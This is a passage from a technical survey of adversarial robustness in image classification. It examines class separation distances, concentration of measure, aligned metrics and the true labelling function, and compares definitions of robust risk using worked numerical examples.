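| Dataset | Budget ε | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
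| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the real labels, every distance is more than twice the budget, so no two balls around differently labelled images overlap. The MNIST budget here is only a third of the usual 0.3. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, point out that half the MNIST distance is 0.369, which is still above 0.3.

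Yang and colleagues excluded a few images when calculating these figures. SVHN contained one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and one clearly mislabelled image. Restricted ImageNet contained three images labelled as both a cat and a dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes in each dataset would be zero. Removing labelling mistakes is reasonable, but an image labelled as both a cat and a dog may lie on the true class boundary.

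They then prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class closest to the input. An input x from class y is at distance 0 from y and at least 2r from every other class. Moving x by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so x stays less than r from y and more than r from the others, and the classifier still picks y. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation of 0.031, the distance to the right class is at most 0.031 and the distance to any other is at least 0.181.

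Neural networks can also represent such a classifier. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that stores every image in a dataset and is certifiably robust on all of them. Yang and colleagues included the test images when training ordinary networks and reached 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Without the test images, their best result in 2020 was about 52%. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the training methods, which generalise poorly to new images, rather than to the data.

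### An upper bound on the distance to the boundary

Yang and colleagues used the measurements to determine whether any classifier could score well on these datasets, but the measurements don't show that each ball contains only one true class. The distance from x to the nearest differently labelled image in a dataset is only an upper bound on ε*(x), because inputs of another class that aren't in the dataset may be closer.

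In the two-coordinate example, suppose the dataset contains only (0.3, 0) and (−2, 0). They are 2.3 apart, so the proof gives a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 1.15. Its boundary is halfway between them, at −0.85. The classifier is accurate and robust on the data, but it is wrong about every input between −0.85 and 0, such as (−0.5, 0), which it labels positive. The point (0.3, 0) is still 0.3 from the true boundary.

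CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. Each has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, other 8-bit images within 8/255 of it.

The closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart, or 54/255. The image halfway between them is 27/255 from each, and its true label can match at most one of theirs. At a radius of 27/255, the assumption that perturbations preserve the true label must therefore fail for at least one of the two images, provided that their own labels are correct. Half the smallest distance between differently labelled images is an upper bound on a dataset's safe radius, which may be far lower.

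Changes smaller than that ceiling can still alter an example's true class. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness of Machine Learning Classifiers*, obtained the same CIFAR-10 distance and proposed testing models with random noise of up to 27/255, arguing that any loss of accuracy at this level is in theory avoidable. They acknowledge that an input's class becomes less certain the farther it is from a labelled example. Random noise of this size may well leave the class unchanged, but worst-case changes don't. At a slightly smaller L∞ limit, most of the answers that Sharif and colleagues collected on their misleading photographs no longer matched the original label. On MNIST, where half the distance between classes is 0.369, Tramèr and colleagues made digits within 0.3 of the originals that people read as different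 digits.

The experiment with random labels is another reason for caution. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125. They take this as a sign that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class. But 0.125 is still about four times the budget, so the same proof guarantees a perfectly accurate and robust classifier for CIFAR-10 training images with meaningless labels. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of the separation seems to exist because any two photographs differ strongly in at least one pixel, whatever they show.

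An artificial dataset shows how misleading the distances can be. Suppose it has 60,000 images of static, each with 3,072 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an image's true class is "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Every bright image will almost certainly be more than 0.9 from every dark image under L∞, over four times the smallest distance in CIFAR-10. The proof then gives a classifier that labels all 60,000 images correctly and is robust to changes of 0.45.

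But the average of so many random values is close to 0.5, with a typical deviation of only 0.005. Moving every value by one step out of 255 can change the true class of more than half the images, and moving them by 8 steps can change it for virtually all of them. The robust classifier gives the wrong answer on every image whose true class changes.

### Why so many points can lie near a boundary

The static images are an example of a general effect called concentration of measure, which Shafahi and colleagues use to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable. Their simplest case is the surface of a sphere of radius 1, split in half at the equator. In three dimensions, extending one half by 0.1 past the equator makes it cover 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the same extension makes it cover all but at most one part in seven million.

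The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates, each is typically around 1/√3072, or 0.018. Nearly every point is therefore very close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north.

A true class needn't be a neat half-sphere. But a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, implies that among all regions covering half the sphere, the half-sphere grows the least when we extend it by a fixed distance. Any other region of that size, however irregular, reaches at least as many points. The argument then runs as follows. Take a class that covers at most half the sphere. Everything outside it covers at least half, so extending the outside by ε swallows nearly the whole sphere, including nearly all of the class. In n dimensions, the share of the sphere that remains inside the class and more than ε from its edge is at most

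√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random example of the class is very likely either misclassified by a classifier or within ε of an input that the classifier labels differently. The proof works for any division of the sphere, including the one made by the true labelling function O. Since O never misclassifies anything, nearly every example is within ε of the edge of its true class. However, the inputs beyond that edge may belong to another class or just be meaningless, and meaningless inputs don't count towards ε*(x). This is a serious limitation for images, because almost every possible grid of pixels is meaningless.

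Real images lie in a cube, since each value is between 0 and 1, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result there. Under L2, the probability that an example is misclassified or within ε of the edge is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with a density of 1 for images spread evenly over all of it. A class spread evenly over half the cube has U = 2. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, at least 87% of its images would then be within reach of the edge, no matter how many pixels they have.

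The formula gives no such guarantee under L∞ at the usual budgets. The static images show that a boundary can be very close under L∞, but it doesn't have to be. If a static image's class depended only on whether its first value was above 0.5, only 6% of the images would be within 8/255 of the boundary.

The result then depends on U, and photographs are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube. Even a class spread evenly over a region where each value can use only half its range has U = 2³⁰⁷², and the L2 bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. That is 37 times the usual ε and a third of the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Photographs are surely packed more tightly than that. Dai and Gifford's theorem relies on the same concentration effect and has the same weakness.

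High dimension alone doesn't put images near a class boundary. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with enlarged MNIST digits. Replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions but doesn't make the digits easier to turn into one another. It doubles both the L2 distances between them and the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier.

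The enlarged digits have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, yet adversarially trained models were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U and brings more of each class near an edge. Because they measured the errors of models, the comparison doesn't measure how close the photographs are to the true boundary. They also concede that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, and without it the theorem gives no value for ε*(x).

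## Why the ideal neighbourhood requires the true labelling function

Finding ε*(x) requires knowing where the true class changes, which depends on the true labelling function O. A distance that placed images of the same class close together and all others farther away would make it possible to draw the neighbourhood without consulting O, but anyone who had such a distance could use it to work out O.

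### A distance that sorts inputs by class

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with O if, for every input x with true class y,

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y.

Every member of x's class must be closer to x than any input from outside the class. For example, a photograph of a tabby on a red sofa must be closer to one of a black cat in the snow than to one of a small dog on the same sofa. Few people would judge similarity that way, so even a distance that perfectly matched human judgements would probably not meet the definition.

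Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with O. The first half of the proof turns the distance into a classifier:

1. Take one labelled example from each class, a₁ to a_C.
2. Take any new input x. Its true class y is unknown, but one of the examples, a_y, belongs to that class and the others don't.
3. Because the distance is aligned, dist(x, a_y) is smaller than dist(x, a_c) for every other class c.
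4. The nearest example is therefore a_y, and copying its label gives the right answer.

This works for every x, so nearest-neighbour classification makes no mistakes. For CIFAR-10, ten labelled photographs would be enough. Under ordinary L2 distance, the same method was right on only about 35% of test images, even with the training set to draw on. (If some inputs are unlabelable, the garbage class needs an example too.)

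The published proof is longer and uses sequences of inputs. It includes the claim that there is always a gap in distance from x between the farthest member of x's class and the nearest input outside the class. Alignment doesn't guarantee this gap, since the two sets of distances can approach the same limit from either side, but the proof doesn't require it.

The second half of the proof constructs a distance from a classifier f that always agrees with O. Let dist(x, x′) be 0 when f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because members of x's class are at distance 0 and everything else is at distance 1.

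With this distance, a ball of radius ½ around a picture of a horse contains every possible picture of a horse and nothing else. In one sense that is the ideal neighbourhood, but it makes a poor benchmark, because a model is robust on any one picture only if it classifies every possible picture of a horse correctly. If it misclassifies one, that picture is in the ball around every horse in the test set, so all of them count as errors.

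An imperfect classifier also yields a distance, but that distance reflects the classifier's mistakes. If the distance were built from the model under test, the model would by construction give the same answer throughout every ball, and no attack could succeed. Using a distance from a different model avoids this circularity, but that model may have its own weaknesses. *LipSim* (2023) describes attacks on DreamSim, a distance learned from human judgements, that changed which of two images DreamSim ranked as closer to a third.

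Tramèr and colleagues conclude that, in general, we can't hope to have an aligned distance. That seems right, but alignment constrains the ordering of all inputs, and a robustness test needs much less.

### What a safe neighbourhood needs

A safe neighbourhood of x has to exclude every input with a different label, but it can also leave out inputs with the same label. Tramèr and colleagues don't work out how much knowledge of O this takes, but the answer follows from their definitions. For this argument, the garbage class counts as a class, so ε*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label.

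A ball is safe if its radius is smaller than ε*(x), so a lower bound on ε*(x) is enough to choose a safe radius. In the earlier example, each input is a pair of numbers and its true class is the sign of x₁. Suppose someone knows only that inputs with x₁ above 0.1 are positive and those with x₁ below −0.1 are negative. They can still be sure that every ball around (0.3, 0) with a radius below 0.2 is safe, although the true distance to the boundary is 0.3.

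Finding the largest correct ball around x requires knowing ε*(x), and knowing ε*(x) for every input determines the boundary. In the example, ε*(x) is |x₁|, which is zero exactly on the boundary, x₁ = 0. The same holds for any division of a continuous space into classes. If x is on the boundary, inputs with another label lie arbitrarily close to it, so ε*(x) = 0. If x isn't on the boundary, some small ball around it contains only its own class, so ε*(x) > 0.

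Given the distances ε*(x), one labelled example in each connected region is also enough to label every input that isn't on the boundary. Moving less than ε*(x) from an input x with a known label can't change the label, and the same reasoning applies again from the new position. For example, (0.9, 0) is positive and a move of 0.8 reaches (0.1, 0), so (0.1, 0) is positive too. Moves towards (−0.5, 0) get shorter as x₁ approaches 0 and never reach the other side. Digital images change in steps of 1/255, so their distances can't shrink to zero, but the distances still locate the boundary to within a step.

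Using smaller radii doesn't avoid the problem if every input still has one. A radius of ε*(x)/10 is zero wherever ε*(x) is zero, and steps a tenth as long can still reach every point in the region. The person in the example doesn't know the boundary because they have no safe radius for inputs with x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1.

Safe benchmarks are still possible. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and a benchmark needs a safe radius only for those. The lemma doesn't rule out a safe radius for a clear photograph of a horse, but such a radius is hard to justify because nobody can inspect every image in the ball. The justification has to come from some general fact, such as how small a change people can see.

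### Two feature spaces

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) includes the true labelling function O in the definition of an adversarial example. It splits both the classifier f and O into two stages. The first extracts features from the input, and the second makes a simple decision from those features. Each set of features has its own distance, written here as d_f for the classifier and d_O for the true labelling function. When people label handwritten digits, for instance, background pixels don't affect their decision, so changing those pixels adds nothing to d_O.

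An input x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

f(x′) ≠ f(x), O(x′) = O(x) and d_O(x, x′) < δ.

Other definitions usually omit the condition O(x′) = O(x). Wang and colleagues point out that omitting it requires assuming that O almost never changes between inputs that are close under d_O. This is the label-preservation assumption again, though it is more plausible with d_O than with pixel distance.

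They call a classifier strong-robust if, for pairs of inputs that are close under d_O and have the same true class, it gives both the same answer with probability above 1 − η, where η is small. Their main theorem covers classifiers whose answer almost never changes between inputs that are close under d_f. Such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if

d_O(x, x′) < δ implies d_f(x, x′) < δ′,

where δ′ is a small distance in the classifier's own feature space. In other words, whenever people's features place two inputs close together, the classifier's features must do so too. (Wang and colleagues call this a "finer" topology for the classifier, though in standard usage it is a coarser one.)

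One unnecessary feature can therefore ruin robustness. For example, the earlier model that predicts the sign of x₁ − 0.1x₂ gives different labels to (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 5), which are at distance zero under d_O. If all the data have x₁ at least 0.2 from zero and x₂ between −1 and 1, the model is still right on every example, so more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues state this result for any classifier that extracts an unnecessary feature, which is too broad. If the decision stage gives x₂ no weight, extracting it does no harm. With the qualification that the classifier actually uses its features, their analysis gives four cases:

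| Uses every feature O needs | Uses an unnecessary feature | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |

The last row includes a classifier that gives every input the same answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it counts as strong-robust and is useless. It makes no unwanted changes of answer because its answer never changes, even when it should. A test that checks only for unwanted changes therefore can't detect invariance-based errors, even with O's own distance.

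They also conclude that the choice of norm doesn't matter if the classifier and O use the same features, because a perturbation that shrinks to zero under one norm does so under every other. This is true in the limit, but benchmarks use fixed radii, where the norm can matter. For example, a ball of radius 1 around the bird photograph contains the brighter version under L∞ but not under L2.

Wang and colleagues argue that a classifier can be useful even to someone who has O and d_O, because in some security problems O is a machine that works but is slow. A virtual machine can determine whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it and monitoring what happens. Classifiers such as PDFRate are faster because they examine the file without opening it. In one attack, a program repeatedly altered malicious files until PDFRate classified them as benign. The virtual machine confirmed that the files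 were still malicious, so nobody had to assume that a small change preserves the label.

For images, people act as O. Wang and colleagues note that the visual system also works in stages, with a series of brain areas re-representing the image before a decision. This supports the general model of feature extraction followed by a decision, but it doesn't provide a formula for d_O.

### Training before the metric is known

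If researchers can't write down the right distance, they might train a model to be robust under every plausible candidate. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) point out that an unnoticeable change to a picture might alter a few pixels, shift the image slightly or rotate it a little, and that no single metric captures all of these. To study the drawbacks of training for every metric, they construct a problem in which a small model can be robust if its designer knows the metric in advance, but not if an attacker chooses the metric afterwards.

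In the simplest version, each input consists of three copies of its class, 0 or 1, each encrypted with a different key. Any change to two of the copies exceeds the attacker's budget under the metric, so those copies are protected, but the attacker may replace the third. Suppose the model has room for only one key. If the designer knows which copies are protected, the model can store the key to one of them and always read the right class. If the designer doesn't know, the attacker finds out which key the model has, picks a metric that leaves that copy exposed, and replaces it with an encryption of the opposite class. The other two copies are still correct, but the model can't read them. A model with all three keys can take a majority vote and is safe under any of the metrics.

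The general theorem uses n encrypted copies and keys of size ℓ, where ℓ is very large. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a type of encryption in which part of a key is useless. For this problem:

- If the metric is known during training, a model of size ℓ can be robust.
- A model of size nℓ can be robust under every metric in the class.
- If the attacker chooses the metric after training, an efficient attack fools every efficient classifier whose model is smaller than nℓ/2.

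Döttling and colleagues give an example with n = 10⁴ and ℓ = 10¹⁰, in which the attacker may change a quarter of the copies. The construction then defeats any model smaller than nℓ/4, or 2.5 × 10¹³, which is 2,500 times the size needed when the metric is known. (The paper prints 2.5 × 10¹², which doesn't match its own parameters.)

The limit on model size is essential because, without it, a model could store all its training data and do the learning once someone revealed the metric. A designer who doesn't know the metric can therefore still achieve robustness in principle, but can't compress the data into a small model.

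The problem is deliberately artificial, since the encryption prevents the model from learning anything about one feature from another. Photographs are different, because a model that has learned to recognise ears may well find it easier to recognise tails, so covering several metrics could be much easier. The theorem proves that uncertainty about the metric can make learning much harder, but it doesn't estimate how much harder for images. The evidence for images is experimental. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, found that training inside an L∞ ball gave little protection against rotations.

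### Whose labels are the true ones?

All of these results treat O as a fixed function. Wang and colleagues define it as noise-free and leave noisy labelling to future work. Tramèr and colleagues approximate it with a group of 40 people, and count an altered digit as having changed class only if at least 70% of them give it the same new label. The choice of definition hardly matters for unaltered MNIST digits, because all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

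The choice of labelling function matters a great deal for ambiguous images. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) describes a cat-dog hybrid from earlier work that looks more like a cat or more like a dog after a slight change. Suppose a series of such hybrids is numbered from 0 (plainly a cat) to 1 (plainly a dog), and each person switches from "cat" to "dog" at a single point, with these points spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. What is the true class of the hybrid at 0.48, and how far is it from the nearest image of the other class?

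| What counts as the true label | Label at 0.48 | Distance to the other class |
|---|---|---|
| the judgement of a person who switches at 0.45 | dog | 0.03 |
| the judgement of a person who switches at 0.60 | cat | 0.12 |
| the majority of raters | cat | 0.02 |
| agreement by at least 70% of raters | none | undefined |
| the most probable class, with as many cats as dogs in the data | cat | 0.02 |
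| the most probable class, with nine dogs for every cat | dog | 0.08 |

The first two people would draw neighbourhoods with opposite labels around the same picture. Only 45% of raters call the picture a dog, so under the 70% rule it has no label and therefore no neighbourhood. The same is true of every picture between 0.42 and 0.58.

The last two rows use the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable class for each input under the true data distribution. We assume that each step of 0.1 towards the dog end makes an image nine times more likely among dogs relative to cats, and that an image at 0.5 is equally likely among both. If there are nine dogs for every cat in the data, the boundary moves to 0.4 and the classifier labels the hybrid a dog, even though the image hasn't changed.

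A plain cat at 0.05 causes none of these difficulties. Nobody calls the image a dog before 0.3, so any radius below 0.25 along this series is safe whichever definition of O we choose. When an image is clear, a lower bound on the safe radius can therefore hold even if people disagree about what O is.

The true label might instead be a fact about the world, such as which animal stood in front of the camera. This works well for an original photograph, since a blurred picture of a dog is a picture of a dog even if most people say "cat". But the camera never took the altered version. If we label that version by the animal that was photographed, no change to the pixels could alter the class, and even the picture with fruit pasted over the bird would count as a bird. Labelling it by what it appears to show would make the label depend on human judgment again. Malicious files don't have this problem,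 because we can run the altered file to check whether it is still malicious.

The most probable class can also differ from people's judgement, O, when the image is unambiguous to them. Tramèr and colleagues try to prove this with an invented dataset, but the proof fails as written. The recorded label depends on the input only through the feature that determines O, so the Bayes-optimal classifier matches O. The idea works if the noise is in that feature instead of the label.

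Suppose the recorded class y is +1 or −1. The first feature, x₁, is y/2 in 99% of cases and −y/2 in the rest. Another 10,000 features each equal y/100 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. People label inputs using only the sign of x₁. Each of the other features provides almost no evidence about y alone, but together they are informative, so the Bayes-optimal classifier uses them all. It agrees with people on more than 99% of inputs. Lowering each of the 10,000 features by 0.05, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, changes the classifier's answer on about 95% of positive inputs. People's answers stay the same, because x₁ would have to move by 0.5 to change them.

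Neither answer is a mistake. Most inputs with those feature values do have the recorded class −1. But people's label can stay the same throughout a neighbourhood while the most probable class changes, so anyone testing a model has to decide which of the two it should predict.

Another obstacle to using class probabilities is that they are defined only for inputs that the data distribution can produce, and Tramèr and colleagues note that adversarial examples might never arise in natural data. Yet people can often label such images easily.

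### Neighbours that nobody can tell apart

Another approach leaves the class out of the definition. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) defines the neighbourhood of x as the set of all inputs that a given person, at a given moment, can't distinguish from x. The other members of the set are x's Doppelgängers. These sets generate what Kamberov calls the perceptual topology, a notion of closeness that needs no norm or radius.

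A set of Doppelgängers can be larger or smaller than an epsilon-ball. Two images that differ only in a region the viewer isn't attending to are Doppelgängers, however much the pixels there have changed. The brighter photograph of the bird isn't a Doppelgänger of the original if the viewer notices the difference, even though both show the same bird.

Kamberov argues that even if x is indistinguishable from y, and y from z, people can often distinguish x from z, depending on the kind of perception. One example uses Weber's law, under which people notice a difference between two quantities only if it is a large enough fraction of their size. If that fraction is 10%, a weight of 100 grams feels the same as one of 109 grams, and 109 feels the same as 118, but people can tell 100 from 118. Studies of colour matching, by contrast, assume that two lights which each match a third also match each other.

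Inputs can form chains in which each is indistinguishable from the next, like the 255 invisible steps that turned a horse into a deer. Any classifier that gives the two ends of a chain different labels must change its label at some step, as O did between horse and deer. If chains connect every input to every other, as they do for weights, any classifier that uses at least two labels must give different labels to two indistinguishable inputs.

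More generally, the chains divide all inputs into groups, with no chain leading from one group to another. A classifier that never splits an indistinguishable pair must give every input in a group the same label. Kamberov shows that such a classifier can use m labels only if there are at least m groups. With fewer groups, any classifier that uses m labels must split some indistinguishable pair, however robustly it is trained, and Kamberov says that the classification problem is not well defined.

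A fade like the one from horse to deer connects any two photographs of the same size, so photographs seem to form a single group. (If indistinguishability were transitive for photographs, nobody could tell the horse from the deer.) Recognising horses is therefore not a well-defined problem by Kamberov's criterion.

"Not well defined" is a harsh description of this. Sorting weights into those above and below 100 grams is well defined in the ordinary sense, even though nobody can sort weights close to 100 grams just by holding them. The result only rules out a guarantee that indistinguishable inputs have the same true label. A model that gives such a pair different labels may be matching O correctly, and only O's labels can show whether it has put the boundary in the right place.

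Kamberov also defines the distance between two inputs as n/(1 + n), where n is the number of steps in the shortest chain between them. Doppelgängers are at distance ½, and inputs that no chain connects are at distance 1. This distance isn't aligned with O either, because the last horse in the fading series is one step from an image that O doesn't label as a horse, but many steps from most other horses.

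Kamberov proves that accuracy and robustness are closely linked when a division into classes keeps every indistinguishable pair together. Suppose that each class makes up 10% of the data, and that any input and its Doppelgängers together make up at least 0.1%. If a model correctly classifies more than 99% of every class, its errors within a class amount to less than 0.1% of the data. That is too little to make up the whole neighbourhood of any input, so every misclassified input has a Doppelgänger that the model classifies correctly. Such a model can become more robust only by becoming more accurate.

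The argument is sound, but photographs don't meet its conditions. Because of the chains, no division can keep every pair together. The near-copies of any one photograph also surely make up far less than 0.1% of all photographs. If they made up one in ten billion, the result would apply only if the model misclassified at most one in a billion members of each class.

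## Competing definitions of adversarial examples and robust risk

An attack on an input x succeeds if the model's answer on the perturbed input, f(x′), differs from the answer it should have given. The norm-bounded definition takes that answer to be the label of x. Other definitions use the model's own answer on x, or the true class of x′. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the literature by this choice and show that it can change the results considerably.

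### Four robust risks

Each definition has a robust risk, which is the probability that the epsilon-ball B(x) around a random input x contains at least one successful attack. With ∃ meaning "there is", the four risks are:

- Corrupted-instance risk: P[ ∃ x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ O(x) ]
- Prediction-change risk: P[ ∃ x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ f(x) ]
- Error-region risk: P[ ∃ x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ O(x′) ]
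- Label-preserving risk: P[ ∃ x′ in B(x) with O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ O(x) ]

The terms corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk come from Diochnos and colleagues. Corrupted-instance risk, the robust error that benchmarks and adversarial training use, is the probability that an attacker can corrupt x so that the model fails to predict the original class of x. Error-region risk is the probability that an attacker can move x to a point whose own true class the model gets wrong. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call these risks "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball", respectively.

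*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) defines the label-preserving risk, which counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives x and x′ the same class. It also excludes inputs that the model gets wrong before the attack, treating them as ordinary errors. Diochnos and colleagues describe this risk as requiring f(x′) to differ from both O(x) and O(x′), which is equivalent to the original definition with two classes but not with more. For example, if an attack turns a horse into a deer and the model answers "cat", the answer is wrong for both images, but Suggala and colleagues would not count it because the true class has changed.

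If the label-preservation assumption holds for every input, the corrupted-instance, error-region and label-preserving risks are the same. The prediction-change risk matches them if the model is also right on every unperturbed input. Without that second condition, it is unclear which input is the adversarial example. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) adopts the usual definition but points out that a model may misclassify the original and correctly classify a neighbour, which leaves open whether the original should count as an adversarial example for its neighbour.

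### A threshold example

Suppose an input is a single number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its true class is 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and an attacker can change x by up to 0.1. The table compares the perfect classifier with one whose threshold is 0.52 and one that always outputs 0.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.52 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, with no attack | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
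| Corrupted-instance risk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prediction-change risk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Label-preserving risk | 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Label-preserving risk without initial mistakes | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.52, the attacker can push inputs between 0.42 and 0.50 above the threshold and inputs between 0.50 and 0.62 below it. These intervals have lengths 0.08 and 0.12, so the corrupted-instance risk is 0.20. The classifier misclassifies only inputs between 0.50 and 0.52. The attacker can reach that strip from starting points between 0.40 and 0.62, so the error-region risk is 0.22. Only the starting points above 0.50 have the same true class as the strip, so the label-preserving risk is 0.12. Excluding the 0.02 that was misclassified before any perturbation reduces this risk to 0.10.

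For any threshold t between 0.4 and 0.6, the two parts of the corrupted-instance risk are 0.6 − t and t − 0.4, which add up to 0.20. No classifier can have a lower risk, by the same pairing argument that gave the 40% minimum in the earlier two-coordinate example. Minimizing the usual objective therefore doesn't identify the correct threshold. A classifier with its threshold at 0.6 has the same robust risk as the perfect one, even though it gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong.

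The prediction-change risk is even less informative because, like Wang and colleagues' strong-robustness, it favours classifiers that ignore their input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects this reading of robustness for that reason. The corrupted-instance risk is never lower than the ordinary error, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes, so an inaccurate classifier cannot have a low risk. Suggala and colleagues' label-preserving risk leaves out initial mistakes, so the classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of zero. They therefore add the ordinary error as a separate term.

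The error-region risk does single out the correct threshold, but it jumps when the threshold is even slightly wrong. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5001 raises the risk from 0 to 0.2001, because every input that a perturbation can move into the small misclassified region now counts. Diochnos and colleagues show that this effect can be severe in high dimensions. They prove that for any classifier of n uniformly random bits with an ordinary error of 1%, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise the error to 50%, which is 117 bits when n is 10,000. The result doesn't apply to photographs, but it shows that the error-region definition isn't lenient.

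### A trade-off produced by the definition

Because adversarial training lowers models' accuracy, many researchers had come to see accuracy and robustness as conflicting goals. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models of the time and found that smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. One suggested reason was that a model must be sensitive to small differences to distinguish similar dog breeds. This sensitivity could be either a weakness or a requirement of the true classes.

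Suggala and colleagues argue that the definition of adversarial risk is the main source of the apparent conflict. The threshold example doesn't quite show this, because the perfect classifier ties for the lowest corrupted-instance risk. But suppose three-quarters of the inputs lie below 0.5 and one quarter above, evenly spread on each side. The perfect classifier still has a risk of 0.20. Moving the threshold to 0.6 protects the 15% of inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 and exposes another 5% between 0.6 and 0.7, so the risk falls to 0.10. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs now scores better on the usual objective than one that is never wrong.

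In this example, all the perfect classifier's "failures" are correct answers about inputs that have crossed 0.5. Its error-region risk is 0, while the classifier with its threshold at 0.6 has an error-region risk of 0.25.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that the same thing happens with overlapping bell curves. In one dimension, let the two classes have standard deviation 1 and centres at μ and −μ, and let the class at μ make up a share π of the data. The threshold with the lowest ordinary error is

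ln((1 − π)/π) / 2μ.

An attack that moves every input by ε towards the other class has the same effect as moving each class centre inwards by ε, so the threshold that minimises the corrupted-instance risk uses μ − ε instead of μ. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm in the threshold formula is 0 and the threshold doesn't move. If π is 0.1, μ is 1 and ε is 0.5, the threshold moves from 1.10 to 2.20. This lowers the corrupted-instance risk from 12.2% to 9.9% but raises the ordinary error from 7.0% to 8.9%.

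Dobriban and colleagues point out that no amount of data or computing power removes this conflict. In an example with three classes in a row, making up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust risk than the Bayes-optimal classifier. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) also finds that the best boundary can be sensitive to the attacker's budget. All of these results measure robust risk against the original label.

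### Suggala's theorem

Let g be the reference classifier, R(f) the ordinary error of f, and R_adv(f) its label-preserving risk without initial mistakes. The theorem has two main conditions: g is Bayes-optimal, and f can be any function at all (any measurable one, strictly speaking). Then for every weight λ ≥ 0, any classifier that minimises

R(f) + λ R_adv(f)

is Bayes-optimal. There is no trade-off, because a single classifier minimises both terms.

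The proof starts from the reference classifier g, which has the lowest possible ordinary error because it is Bayes-optimal. Its adversarial risk is zero because the definition counts only perturbations that leave g's answer unchanged. Any classifier that matches g on the sum must therefore also have the lowest ordinary error. Suggala and colleagues prove a similar result for the logistic loss, a smooth loss used in training, provided that the probability of either class always differs from one half by at least some fixed amount.

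They add that ordinary training is enough if there is only one Bayes-optimal rule. This is too strong, because they treat two rules as the same if the rules differ only on a set of probability zero, and an attacker can still choose inputs from that set. Suppose a classifier has its threshold at 0.5 but gives the wrong answer on every fraction. A randomly drawn real number is almost never a fraction, so the ordinary error is zero. But every interval contains fractions, so every input has a misclassified neighbour. No one would train such a classifier, and digital images take only finitely many values, but the example shows that perfect accuracy on random data doesn't guarantee robustness.

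Suggala and colleagues also determine when the usual definition is harmless. Under their margin condition, the probability that an input lies within ε of another that g labels differently is zero. If some Bayes-optimal rule meets it, minimising the usual objective also gives a Bayes-optimal classifier. If none does, a large enough λ leads to a classifier that isn't Bayes-optimal. In the uniform threshold example, with the original label in place of the label-preserving condition, the objective for t between 0.4 and 0.6 is

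0.2λ + (1 − λ)|t − 0.5|.

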